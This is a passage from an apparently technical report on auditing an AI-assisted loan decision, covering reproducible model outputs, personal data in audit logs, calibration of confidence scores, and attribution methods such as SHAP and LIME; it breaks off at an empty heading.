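The summary of the bank letter is much harder to reproduce. One reason is sampling, the partly random choice of each next token (a word or part of a word). A setting called temperature controls how often the software picks less likely tokens. When the temperature is above zero, a replay needs the seed, the number from which the software generates its random choices. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes an option in SGLang, a program for running language models, to set a seed for each request. With the developers' other changes in place, the same input and seed give the same output at any temperature.

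The model may also no longer be available. An exact release identifier identifies the model the lender would need, but the provider may have since replaced it. To replay summaries, a lender must either run a model whose files it holds or find a provider that keeps old releases available.

The output can change even with the same files and a temperature of zero, at which the software always picks the most likely token. Computers store numbers with a limited number of digits, so the order of addition can affect a sum. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published in September 2025, gives an extreme example. A computer that adds 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracts 10²⁰ returns 0, because the 0.1 is lost in rounding, but it returns 0.1 if it subtracts 10²⁰ from 10²⁰ before adding 0.1.

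Thinking Machines Lab traced the differences mainly to batch size, the number of requests a server handles together, which varies with how many people are using the service. Batch size affects how the software divides up long sums, which slightly shifts the probability of each possible next token. This rarely matters, but if two tokens are almost equally likely, the shift can change which one ranks first, and all the later text then follows from a different token. Many engineers had blamed parallel processors finishing their work in an unpredictable order, but this is not the main cause, because the calculations in question give identical results when they run again on an identical batch.

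To see how often this happens, the lab gave the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to Qwen3-235B, an openly available model, 1,000 times at temperature zero. It got 80 distinct completions, and the most common one appeared only 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. They first differed at the 103rd token, where 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City".

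The lab then replaced the parts of the software that do these sums with versions that add in the same order whatever the batch size. All 1,000 completions were then identical. The lab measured the slowdown on a smaller model, Qwen3-8B, where 1,000 short outputs took 26 seconds with the standard software, 55 seconds with the first version of the fix and 42 seconds after an improvement. The lab had not put much effort into speed.

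Other developers have since reduced the slowdown. LMSYS reported an average of about 34%, against about 62% for the lab's improved version, but still recommended the setting mainly for debugging. The setting did not yet support mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of the network for each token. On busy servers, the slowdown can also affect other requests. In a test by *LLM-42* (2026), one request that needed a repeatable answer slowed down the ten others in its batch, and the server's total output fell by 56%. LLM-42 instead checks only the outputs that have to be repeatable and redoes them where necessary. *CoRun* (2026) likewise argues that making every calculation independent of batch size is stricter than necessary, and measured a slowdown of up to 36 times for one kind of matrix multiplication.

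*Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) reviews several of these fixes and calls exact repetition "a tractable engineering problem". That seems right for organisations that run their own models, but a lender that rents one depends on the provider to offer the setting. Results can also differ between processor types and software versions, so the decision record would have to include both.

If the lender cannot repeat a run exactly, it can still learn from reruns by treating them as a sample. It could summarise page 1 of the bank letter 100 times and the full letter another 100 times. If the reason for the missed payment appears in none of the first 100 summaries and 96 of the second 100, the missing page almost certainly explains the omission. The lender also needs to have stored the original summary in full, because reruns cannot show which version the employee saw.

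### What a matching replay proves

A match is evidence that the recorded version produced the recorded output from the recorded inputs. The evidence is stronger when there is more output to match. Many models would return "refuse" for this applicant, so a match on that word proves little, but a different model would be unlikely to produce the same 300-word summary.

A mismatch between the rerun and the record is harder to interpret. With ordinary software for language models, it could mean that somebody altered the record or used another version, or only that the server was busier that day. If the same hardware and software give repeatable results, an investigator can rule out server load. So exact repetition matters more to an auditor than to the lender's customers, who wouldn't care which of two equally good summaries they got.

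Even a replay that matches exactly doesn't show why the model answered as it did. Two versions of the credit model could both give this applicant 23.1%, one by relying heavily on income and the other on postcode. Replaying either would give 23.1% again, so a reviewer could tell them apart only by testing a different income or postcode.

### Personal data in the log

The features that make a record useful to an investigator also put the people in it at risk. The lender's log holds the applicant's income and bank letter, and it shows that employee 117 spent 48 seconds on the case. *Audit Trails* warns that logs should not be used to justify surveillance of workers or users, and recommends recording as little personal content as possible.

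In the EU, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) limits how long an organisation may keep personal data, while other laws set minimum periods for keeping records. *Guidelines 02/2025 on processing of personal data through blockchain technologies* (2026), published by the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's data protection authorities, require erasure once the organisation has achieved its purposes and any retention period set by regulation has expired. In principle, the lender therefore keeps the record until both conditions are met, then deletes it. The boundary is less clear in practice. An EDPB consultation report (2026) lists perceived tensions between the GDPR and the identity checks that anti-money-laundering rules require.

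When the lender has to delete the applicant's entry, removing it from a simple hash chain looks like tampering, because nobody can recompute the entry's hash. The usual solution is to store the personal details separately and put only their hash in the chain. The lender can then delete the details and leave the chain intact.

But the remaining hash may still be personal data. If the log contains a plain hash of the applicant's monthly income, anyone can hash every whole number of euros up to 10,000 and look for the match, which takes a computer less than a second. Storing personal inputs as hashes, as Solozobov recommends, is therefore not enough. The EDPB advises adding a salt (a long random value) or a secret key before hashing, and storing it separately from the log. While the lender holds the salt, the hash still counts as personal data. Once the lender deletes the salt, nobody should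 be able to link the hash to the applicant, as long as the salt never leaked and the hash function remains secure. The EDPB's guidelines address blockchains and apply only partly to those controlled by a single organisation, but the same guessing attack works on plain hashes in any log.

Encryption is another way to delete data without breaking the chain. The lender encrypts each applicant's details and later destroys the key, making them unreadable. Separate keys also allow narrow disclosure. In the design by Bindschaedler and colleagues, an auditor investigating three events out of a thousand gets three keys and can't use them to open anything else.

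The limits arise because the software in that design computes each event's key from a key for the whole batch. Destroying only the applicant's key achieves nothing, because the lender can compute it again. Destroying the batch key makes the other applicants' records unreadable too, unless the lender re-encrypts them first. The batch key in turn comes from a master secret, so the same problem arises one level up. A court that obtains a batch key can read the entire batch. An independent random key for each applicant would avoid these problems, but the lender would have to store many more keys and later destroy every backup copy of the applicant's key. Bindschaedler and colleagues do not claim that destroying keys satisfies the GDPR. The EDPB notes that encrypted personal data is still personal data, and that even good encryption will eventually be breakable.

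Redaction removes personal details before they enter the log. *Audit Trails* suggests logging hashes and redacted summaries that point to fuller records under stricter control. Redaction works well for details that no reviewer needs, such as an account number in the bank letter, but is riskier for the text around them. A program that removes health information might delete the sentence saying that the applicant missed a payment while in hospital, which is the sentence the summary left out. If the lender kept no fuller copy, no investigator can discover the omission. Redaction can also leave people identifiable, since a job title and a small town may identify someone without a name.

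Tiered access keeps the full record but limits who can read it. A manager might see only times and outcomes, while an investigator with an approved case can open the bank letter. The lender should also log each time someone reads the record, which creates more data about its employees. Access limits reduce the harm from curiosity and carelessness, but they can't meet a duty to erase because they don't delete anything.

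A mistake in the record is easier to handle than a deletion. The lender can append an entry with the correct income, €2,773, and leave the old entry in place, because the model did use €2,560.

Deletion always destroys some evidence. Once the details and their salt or key are gone, an auditor can still use the fingerprint to check the entries around it, but nobody can replay the decision or learn the applicant's income. If the lender deletes the record on schedule and the applicant complains a month later, an intact chain can show only that an entry once existed.

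## Confidence scores and what they tell a reviewer

An intact record and a matching replay can prove that credit model 5.1 returned 23.1% for the refused applicant, but they don't show whether that was a good estimate. A reviewer would look for a confidence figure to judge that, but developers use "confidence" for several different measurements.

### Where confidence figures come from

A classifier outputs a probability for each category it can assign to a case. The credit model has two categories, default and repayment, and learned its probabilities from past loans. Its 23.1% is an estimate of how often borrowers with figures like these default. The model would return an equally precise number for an applicant unlike anyone in its training data, or for one whose income the pay converter got wrong.

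A language model computes a probability for each possible next token. Multiplying the probabilities of the tokens it chose gives a probability for the whole text:

p(y | x) = p(y₁ | x) × p(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × p(y_T | x, y₁, …, y_{T−1})

Here x is the prompt and y₁ to y_T are the tokens of the output. Multiplying the token probabilities gives long texts very small values, so researchers often take the Tth root before comparing texts of different lengths, as Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) explain in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*. The result measures how likely the model was to write these exact words, not how likely they are to be true. "The applicant missed a payment in May" and "In May, the applicant missed a payment" make the same claim, but each gets only part of that claim's probability. Providers of closed models often withhold token probabilities, so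 a lender that rents its language model may have none to log.

Another method is to ask a model the same question several times and count how often it gives the same answer. Agreement measures how stable the answer is, but it can't expose a mistake that the model makes every time. Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026), in *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, put 99 trivia questions to DeepSeek Flash and Claude Sonnet 5, then asked each question three more times. DeepSeek Flash got nine wrong, and it repeated the same wrong answer all three times for four of them. The same happened with two of Claude Sonnet 5's eight errors. In the loan case, a reviewer would learn nothing about page 2 of the bank letter from perfect agreement among summaries of page 1.

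The simplest way to get a confidence score is to ask the model for one, but the reply is itself generated text. *Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* (2026), a position paper, argues that training teaches a model the phrases people use when they feel sure, but not how reliable those phrases are. That seems too dismissive, since stated confidence separated right answers from wrong ones better than agreement did in the trivia test. However, stated confidence does depend on how the question is worded. When Meyer and colleagues reworded the question without changing its meaning or the answers being rated, the score crossed an 80% threshold for between 4% and 9% of the answers.

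### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction outputs a set of possible answers instead of one answer with a confidence score. *Conformal Prediction for Natural Language Processing* (2024) describes the procedure. Suppose the lender's program sorts bank letters by the reason for a missed payment: illness, job loss, bank error or other.

1. The lender takes 99 letters that the program did not learn from and that staff have already labelled. Each letter gets a score of 1 minus the probability the program gave to the correct reason, so a bad miss gets a high score.
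2. For 90% coverage, the lender sorts the scores and takes the 90th smallest. Suppose it is 0.85.
3. For each new letter, the program outputs every reason with a score of 0.85 or less, meaning a probability of at least 15%. If it gives illness 55%, bank error 30%, job loss 10% and other 5%, the set is "illness or bank error".

*Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) states the coverage guarantee as P(Y ∈ C(X)) ≥ 1 − α. In the example, Y is the correct reason, C(X) is the set for letter X, and α is 0.1. The guarantee requires the data to be exchangeable, meaning that their joint probability is the same in any order. If the new letter is exchangeable with the other 99, its score is equally likely to rank anywhere from 1st to 100th, so it has at least a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90.

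The guarantee is an average over cases. A program that covers 95% of typed letters and 70% of handwritten ones reaches 90% overall if four letters in five are typed, but that figure overstates its coverage for someone whose bank writes by hand. The method is also harder to apply to a free-text summary, which has no short list of possible answers.

### Calibration and its formula

Calibration describes many outputs together, so no single output can be well or badly calibrated. Suppose a program reads incomes from payslips and states a confidence for each, and staff check 100 of its outputs. It stated 95% for 60 of them, and 51 of those (85%) were right. It stated 60% for the other 40, and 26 of those (65%) were right. Expected calibration error (ECE) averages the gaps between confidence and accuracy, weighted by the size of each group:

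ECE = Σ (n_b ÷ N) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b| = 0.6 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.08

N is the number of outputs, and n_b is the number in group b. The program's confidence is off by 8 percentage points on average. This average does not show the direction of the error. The program was overconfident when it stated 95% and underconfident when it stated 60%.

ECE also depends on how the checker groups the outputs into bins. If the lender puts all 100 outputs into one bin, the average confidence is 81% and the accuracy is 77%, so the ECE halves to 0.04 although no output has changed. Someone comparing two ECE figures needs to know which bins were used for each.

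### Ranking right answers above wrong ones

A program that labelled all 100 payslips 77% would get a perfect ECE of zero, but an employee couldn't use its scores to decide which payslips to check first. That requires discrimination, which in statistics means giving right answers higher confidence than wrong ones. The usual measure is AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. A perfect ranking gets 1 and a random one gets 0.5. The payslip program gets about 0.64, and the one that labels every payslip 77% gets 0.5.

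The Brier score reflects both calibration and discrimination. It averages the squared difference between each confidence figure and the result, counting a right answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0, so a lower score is better. The payslip program scores 0.1745 and a constant confidence of 77% scores 0.1771, so by this measure the program is slightly more useful despite its worse ECE.

A model's confidence scores can rank problems fairly well even when the scores themselves are far off. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, had OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra list 100 open problems in geometric analysis that it gave itself at least a 50% chance of solving. They removed 13 unsuitable problems. The model's average stated chance for the remaining 87 was 61.7%, but it solved only nine, or 10.3%. The expected calibration error (ECE)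 was 0.513, while the AUROC was 0.714. The model solved four of the 17 problems to which it gave at least a 75% chance, and five of the other 70. A mathematician could use the stated chances to choose where to start, but not to predict how many proofs would result. The AUROC is a rough estimate because there were only nine successes, some of which shared a method of proof.

### The 23% and the refused applicants

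The 23% in the loan case is the model's estimate of the chance that the applicant will default, not how certain the model is of that estimate. Suppose one lender has seen 1,150 defaults among 5,000 similar borrowers and another has seen three among 13. Both would estimate 23%, but the second lender has far less reason to trust the estimate. The sample record expresses this uncertainty as a range of 17% to 30%. The employee never saw that range, which extends below the 20% refusal line.

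The lender has to check whether about 23% of all applicants with that score default, since any one borrower with a 23% risk will probably repay. But it refuses those applicants, so it never learns whether they would have repaid. *Characterizing Fairness Over the Set of Good Models Under Selective Labels* (2021) calls this the selective labels problem, in which the decision determines which cases get a known outcome (a label). The problem affects training as well as checking. *Shallow Self-Learning for Reject Inference in Credit Scoring* (2019) points out that scoring models learn from accepted applicants, who differ from applicants in general.

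Lenders try to fill the gap with reject inference, estimating how refused applicants would have behaved. *Fighting Sampling Bias* (2024) uses a separate, simpler model to label some of them, partly because that model extrapolates better beyond the values in the lender's data. A calibration check against such labels partly tests one model against another. *How Costly is Noise?* (2021) instead uses refused mortgage applicants' credit reports to see whether they had fallen behind on any other credit product 24 months later. This observed behaviour is better evidence, but a person who keeps up with a credit card might still have failed to repay a mortgage.

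The most direct check is to approve a random sample of applicants whom the lender would normally refuse, but this is expensive, and a small sample gives an imprecise estimate. With 200 applicants scored at 23%, the default rate would have a margin of error of about 6 percentage points, so the lender still couldn't tell whether the true rate was above 20%. Cutting the margin to 3 points would take about 760 loans, of which roughly 175 would default. Refusals that employees overturned can't replace a random sample, because the employees presumably picked the applicants who looked most likely to repay.

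### Measurements of current language models

Developers publish little about calibration. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense looked through public reports on nine recent models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and found no calibration results in any. OpenAI's older report on GPT-4 included them and showed that training on human feedback had made calibration worse. Most of the current evidence therefore comes from outside researchers, who each use their own tasks.

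Several studies compare average stated confidence with the share of correct outputs. In the preregistered study *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026), 11 models answered six sets of questions. Sánchez (2026), in *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, had models answer questions from a folder of invented financial documents. *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI* (2026) reports how well models identify the author of a text.

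In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026), agents estimated whether a proposed software fix would work. Li, Yu and colleagues asked research agents for their confidence at every step of a long search (*Last Step Matters*, 2026).

| Study | Model | Task | Average stated confidence | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues | 11 models, mostly from 2024 and 2025 | Six question sets | 88% | 79% |
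| Sánchez | GPT-5.6 Sol | Financial documents, relevant files only | 98.5% | 82.9% |
| *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI* | Claude Fable 5.2 | Naming an author | 17.5% | 27% |
| Same | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Naming an author | 43% | 5% |
| Kaddour and colleagues | GPT-5.2-Codex | Judging a software fix | 73% | 35% |
| Same | Gemini 3 Pro | Judging a software fix | 77% | 22% |
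| Same | Claude Opus 4.5 | Judging a software fix | 61% | 27% |
| Li and colleagues | Five open models | Research, halfway through | 77% | 31% |
| Same | Five open models | Research, at the end | 65% | 31% |

Overconfidence is common, but Claude Fable 5.2's accuracy was higher than its stated confidence. The gap between GPT-5.6 Sol's confidence and accuracy is probably smaller than it looks, because Sánchez's automatic grader marked some correct answers wrong for using a different date format or abbreviation. The test also had only 41 questions, which each model answered three times.

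Question difficulty seems to affect calibration at least as much as the choice of model. Michael and colleagues found that models were overconfident on hard tests and underconfident on easy ones. When models had to guess a person's age at death to within a year, they stated an average confidence of 34.2%, but the true chance of being right was 9.6%.

A lender can't assume that a model's calibration on a public test will hold for bank letters, because the same model can do well on one test and badly on another. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview did best, with Brier scores of 0.103. Guessing at random and stating 25% confidence would score 0.1875. Five models did worse than that, and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite was last at 0.367. Scale AI also calculates calibration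 error from the confidence models state on Humanity's Last Exam, a much harder set of 2,500 questions. Its February 2026 results, reproduced in the encyclopedia article *Humanity's Last Exam*, give errors of 46% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 50% for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. Some answers in that exam's key may be wrong, which would make models look more overconfident than they are, but probably not by enough to explain errors this large.

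ffrench-Constant and colleagues also conclude that the most accurate model was not the best calibrated. This is weak evidence that the two properties diverge, because the two leading models have the same Brier score to three decimal places.

### Long answers

If nine of a summary's ten statements are right, a single confidence score for the whole text doesn't show a reviewer which statement to check. Liu and Wang (2026), in *Think Through Uncertainty*, therefore train models to attach a confidence estimate to each claim. *Claim-Level Confidence Calibration for Reliable Decision Making with Large Language Models* (2026) also splits answers into claims, so that the uncertain ones can be sent to a person or prompt a search for more evidence.

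There is little data on how well this works with current models. Meyer and colleagues had DeepSeek Flash write 100 biographical claims and give its confidence in each, then checked the claims against Wikipedia. The average confidence was 92% for the 83 claims that Wikipedia supported and 83% for the five that it contradicted. One of those five had a confidence of at least 90%, but five claims are too few for a reliable estimate. Confidence scores are even harder to test on research reports because, as *Towards Trustworthy Report Generation* (2026) observes, reports have no definitive reference answers.

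Confidence scores for each claim also don't show whether anything was left out. Every sentence in the summary of the bank letter could deserve 99% confidence even if the summary omitted the reason for the missed payment.

### Agents

An agent's confidence could refer to its next step or to the whole task. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) defines it for the whole task, because many routes can lead to success and there may be no single correct next step. Confidence at step t should then match P(Y = 1 | h_t), the probability of eventual success given everything that has happened so far.

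Research agents' confidence scores are a poor guide to whether they will succeed until they finish the task. Li and colleagues tested stated confidence and several measures based on token probabilities, and halfway through a task none had an average AUROC above 0.60. At the end, stated confidence reached 0.85. The agents often switched from one line of search to another, so their confidence halfway through was often about a line they later dropped. Agents changed direction less often in coding tasks, where stated confidence halfway through had an AUROC between 0.66 and 0.78.

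The agents that judged software fixes had confidence scores that barely separated working fixes from failing ones, with AUROCs between 0.51 and 0.58, possibly because the agents could read the code but not run it. Kaddour and colleagues improved calibration by telling the agents to look for bugs, which cut GPT-5.2-Codex's ECE from 0.42 to 0.30. Platt scaling, which fits a curve that converts raw confidence into observed success rates, cut the ECE to 0.01. But it keeps the tasks in the same order, so the AUROC stayed at 0.58. From the corrected scores, a reviewer would know that roughly a third of the fixes work, but would have little idea which ones.

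A model's internal representations (the numbers it computes on the way to an output) may provide better signals. *Do Agents Know When They Succeed?* (2026) compared ways of predicting an agent's success in nine combinations of model and environment. Methods that read these representations had the best AUROC and Brier score in all nine, and token probabilities ranked worst. A lender needs access to the model's internals to use the better methods.

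### When the data change

A calibration check measures how well scores match outcomes only for the cases it tested. If unemployment rises, the credit model still returns 23% for the same figures, but applicants with that score might default 31% of the time. Conformal sets also lose their guarantee, because the new applicants are no longer exchangeable with the old ones. Platt scaling and similar corrections, which *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) surveys, also rely on data that resemble the new cases.

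Sánchez shows a milder version of this with a language model. Claude Fable 5 was well calibrated when its folder contained only the relevant files, with an average confidence of about 92% and an accuracy of 89%. When Sánchez made the search harder by adding irrelevant documents, the model's confidence fell to about 88%, too small a drop to match the fall in its accuracy to 81% (among the answers that came with a confidence figure).

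The lender may notice the change late. It can compare this month's incomes and job lengths with last year's immediately, but it has to wait months or years to see which borrowers default. A change in how income relates to default would not show up in the inputs.

### How a threshold sends cases to people

Organisations often use confidence scores to decide which outputs a person checks. The software accepts outputs at or above a threshold and queues the rest for review. With a threshold of 80%, the payslip program would send staff the 40 outputs marked 60%, which include 14 of its 23 errors. The other nine errors would go through unchecked.

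If a check costs €10 and an unnoticed error costs €200, checking saves money whenever the chance of an error is above 5%, assuming the employee would catch it. Of the outputs marked 95%, 15% are wrong, so skipping the check costs an average of €30 per output. The stated confidence implies an average of only €10, the same as the cost of a check, so the calculation works only if confidence scores are calibrated.

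Raising the confidence threshold below which tasks are flagged catches more failures but also gives reviewers more successful tasks to check. When Li and colleagues flagged finished research tasks with a confidence below 80%, they caught 46% of all failures, and 95% of the flagged tasks had failed. Raising the threshold to 90% caught 76% of failures, and 88% of the flagged tasks had failed. Halfway through the tasks, the 90% threshold caught 96% of failures, mostly because it flagged nearly every task. Of the tasks flagged at that point, 64% failed, compared with 62% of all tasks.

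Some models report such high confidence in all their answers that a threshold flags none of their errors. GPT-5.6 Sol put all 123 of its answers from the relevant files at 90% or higher, so sending reviewers only the answers below 90% would have caught none of its errors. Agents may need more than one threshold because, according to *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026), confidence that a tool call is necessary can be too high while confidence in the final answer is too low, or the reverse.

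The lender should route the loan case by the score's range, not by the 23% alone. A range of 17% to 30% crosses the refusal line, so the reviewer should spend more than 48 seconds on the case. A range of 38% to 53% lies entirely above the line and leaves less doubt. Neither range would reveal the faulty pay conversion, because nothing in the model's input shows that the income is wrong.

Routing can also create a selective labels problem. If employees check only low-confidence outputs, the lender never learns how many confident ones are wrong. The lender should also send employees a random sample of the outputs above the threshold.

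### What to log and show

The sample record already holds the raw score and the date of the last calibration check. For each confidence figure, a decision record should also hold:

- the corrected score, if the lender applies a correction such as Platt scaling
- the method, including the exact question for a stated number, the number of repeats for agreement, or the coverage level for a conformal set
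- the threshold for sending cases to people, and where the software sent this one
- the number and kind of cases in the last calibration check, and the range of scores with known outcomes

The last of these would have helped the investigator in the loan case. An entry such as "checked January 2026 on approved loans, no outcomes above 20%" would have shown that the January check did not cover scores as high as the refused applicant's.

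The employee needs less, and an exact-looking percentage can lead people to trust an output too much. The screen could show an estimated risk of 23%, a range of 17% to 30%, the 20% line and a note that the lender has no repayment data for applicants above it. For the payslip program, "51 of the last 60 outputs marked 95% were right" is more useful than "95%". The screen should also show that the summary of the bank letter has no confidence figure and covers only one of the two pages.

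## Finding the drivers when a model has named inputs

A reviewer who knows how far to trust the 23% still doesn't know which of the applicant's details produced it. Every input to a scoring model has a name, so the possible drivers are easy to list, but dividing one number among them is hard. The division depends on choices that reviewers rarely see, especially whom the attribution method compares the applicant with.

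### A loan worked by hand

Credit model 5.1 is too complicated to work through on paper, so this example uses a smaller, invented model and a different applicant, whose calculated risk is also 23%. The model has three inputs: the debt ratio (the share of yearly income spent on debt payments), the number of missed payments, and yearly income in thousands of euros.

score = −1.90 + 4 × debt ratio + 0.35 × missed payments − 0.05 × income

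The score is the log-odds of default, which is the natural logarithm of the chance of default divided by the chance of repayment. The formula 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−score)) converts the score into a probability of default. Log-odds keep the arithmetic simple because each input adds a fixed amount per unit, whatever the other inputs are.

An attribution needs a reference to compare each input against. Each input's share is its weight multiplied by the difference between the applicant's value and the reference's value. The table shows these shares for two references, one with little debt and one with the same debt ratio as the applicant.

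| | Applicant | Low-debt reference | Share | Equal-debt reference | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debt ratio | 0.45 | 0.30 | +0.60 | 0.45 | 0 |
| Missed payments | 2 | 0 | +0.70 | 1 | +0.35 |
| Income (€ thousand) | 36 | 30 | −0.30 | 30 | −0.30 |
| Score | −1.20 | −2.20 | +1.00 | −1.25 | +0.05 |
| Risk of default | 23% | 10% | | 22% | |

When the applicant is compared with the low-debt reference, missed payments are the largest driver and the debt ratio is a close second. When the same applicant is compared with the equal-debt reference, the debt ratio is no longer a driver, although the model hasn't changed. Both sets of shares are correct, but they are based on different comparisons, and a comparison with someone who has the same debts can't show the effect of those debts.

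An employee who saw only the equal-debt shares might think the debt ratio had no effect on the refusal, but a ratio of 0.40 would have lowered the risk to 19.8%, below the lender's 20% limit. The choice of reference could also change which reasons a lender lists where the law requires it to explain a credit refusal.

### Shapley values

The calculation is easy because the model is a sum. In most models the effect of one input depends on the others, so the shares depend on the order in which the inputs change from the reference's values to the applicant's. This happens even in the small model if the lender wants shares of the probability instead of the log-odds. With the low-debt reference, changing the debt ratio first raises the risk from 10.0% to 16.8%, about 7 percentage points. Changing it last raises the risk from 14.2% to 23.1%, about 9 points.

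Shapley values, which come from game theory, average over all the possible orders. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, applied them to machine learning under the name SHAP:

φᵢ = Σ [|S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! ÷ n!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

Here φᵢ is the share of input i, n is the number of inputs, and the sum runs over every set S of the other inputs. v(S) is the model's output when the inputs in S have the applicant's values and the rest count as absent. The last bracket is the change in output when input i joins S, and the fraction is the proportion of orders in which exactly the inputs in S come before input i. Averaging over the six possible orders of three inputs assigns 7.9 points to the debt ratio, 9.3 to missed payments and −4.0 to income, which make up the 13-point gap between the reference's risk and the applicant's.

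Lundberg and Lee proved that, among methods that explain an output by adding up a share for each input, only Shapley values, the basis of SHAP, have three properties: the shares sum to the output, an absent input gets no share, and if a model changes so that an input contributes at least as much as before, its share does not fall. The proof applies only after someone has decided what "absent" means. Few models can run with an input left blank, so the software fills the gap, usually with values from a reference person or an average over a background set of past applicants. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026) notes that tabular data seldom offer a neutral reference, and that choosing zero, the mean or the median can fundamentally shift the attribution.

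The number of sets of inputs doubles with each added input, so a model with 20 inputs has more than a million. Most software therefore tests only a sample of them. Kernel SHAP, one of Lundberg and Lee's methods, fits a regression to the sampled outputs, weighted so that its coefficients approximate the Shapley values.

### Local surrogates, gradients and counterfactuals

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME, which explains a complicated model by fitting a simple one around a single case. This simple model is called a local surrogate. For a loan, the procedure has four steps:

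1. The software makes many variants of the applicant's file by changing inputs at random.
2. It runs the lender's model on each variant.
3. It gives each variant a weight of exp(−D² ÷ σ²), where D is its distance from the real file and σ sets how quickly the weight falls with distance.
4. It fits a simple model, usually a weighted sum of a few inputs, to the outputs. The weights in that sum are the explanation.

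LIME can expose faults that accuracy figures don't reveal. Ribeiro and colleagues tried it on a classifier that distinguished newsgroup posts about atheism from those about Christianity, with 94% accuracy on unseen posts. The explanation of one prediction rested on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those belonged to the atheism group. LIME's main weakness is that no weighted sum will fit the model's output well if that output curves sharply even near the case being explained. The software can measure and report the misfit. The fit also depends on which variants the software happens to draw. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) examines this and other sources of uncertainty.

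Gradient methods use the model's internal mathematics instead of trial inputs. The gradient is the slope of the output at the applicant's values, meaning how fast the output changes as each input moves slightly. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017) introduced Integrated Gradients, which accumulates the slope along a straight line from a reference x′ to the applicant x:

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′)) ÷ ∂xᵢ dα

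As α goes from 0 to 1, the point moves from the reference to the applicant. These methods suit neural networks but don't work on decision trees, because a tree's output changes in steps and its slope is zero almost everywhere.

A counterfactual explanation gives a changed version of the input that would have led to a different decision, instead of giving shares. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, proposed it as a way for people to understand a decision, contest it or get a different one in future. With one fewer missed payment, this applicant would have scored −1.55, a risk of 17.5%, and got the loan.

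| Method | Takes in | Does | Result for the loan |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP | Model outputs, the applicant, a reference | Averages each input's effect over all orders | +0.60, +0.70, −0.30 against the low-debt reference |
| LIME | Model outputs, the applicant, a rule for making variants | Fits a simple model to nearby outputs | Roughly 4, 0.35 and −0.05 per unit, if it fits the raw inputs to the log-odds |
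| Gradient | The model's internals, the applicant | Computes the slope at one point | 4, 0.35 and −0.05 per unit |
| Integrated Gradients | The model's internals, the applicant, a reference | Accumulates slopes along a path | The same as SHAP here, because the model is linear |
| Counterfactual | Model outputs, the applicant, the threshold | Searches for a change that reverses the decision | One missed payment fewer: 17.5%, approved |

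A decision usually has more than one counterfactual. A debt ratio of 0.40 would reverse this refusal, and so would an income of €40,000, since each gives a risk of 19.8%. But a counterfactual can easily describe an unlikely person. The income one holds the debt ratio at 0.45, so it describes someone who got a pay rise and took on more debt. The applicant now pays €16,200 a year on debts. If those payments stayed the same and income rose to €40,000, the debt ratio would fall to 0.405 and the risk would be 17.1%.

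### Methods that disagree on the same case

In the loan case, the gradient ranks the debt ratio first, with a slope of 4 against 0.35, while SHAP ranks missed payments first. Neither ranking is wrong, but the gradient depends on the units. If the lender stored the debt ratio as 45 instead of 0.45, its slope would be 0.04 and it would rank last.

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, found that conflicts between explanations are routine. Of the 25 data scientists they interviewed, 21 had often met them. One had seen two explanations disagree about whether a bankruptcy counted for or against refusing a loan. The researchers then compared six methods on four datasets. With a neural network trained on criminal-justice data, ten of the 15 pairs of methods ranked the inputs in partly opposite orders for several defendants. Disagreement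 tended to be stronger on a set of 1,000 German loan applicants, which has more inputs. In 86% of responses, practitioners shown conflicting explanations described an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or said they had no way to choose. However, LIME and Kernel SHAP agreed closely on photographs divided into regions, with a rank correlation of 0.90.

Explanations may not be comparable even when they all come from one method. Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, found that SHAP can list different top drivers for the same decision. In their example, a model refuses a loan with high confidence to an applicant from the same German dataset. One SHAP run lists the credit amount, existing credit lines and loan duration as the top three drivers. Another run on the same model and applicant lists savings, the state of the checking account and credit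 history. The runs differ because the software fills in absent inputs from a random sample of past applicants. Hwang and colleagues used samples of 100, which they report is a common size in SHAP's official tutorials.

In their tests, this sampling caused more disagreement on the larger datasets, while retraining the model generally caused more on the smaller ones. High confidence in the prediction did not guarantee a stable explanation. Summarising past applicants as a few typical profiles instead gave results that varied less between runs but could be far from those for the full training data, so a lender could get the same misleading explanation every time. Hwang and colleagues also could not control one source of randomness inside Kernel SHAP, so they don't attribute all the variation to the samples of applicants.

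### Impossibility results

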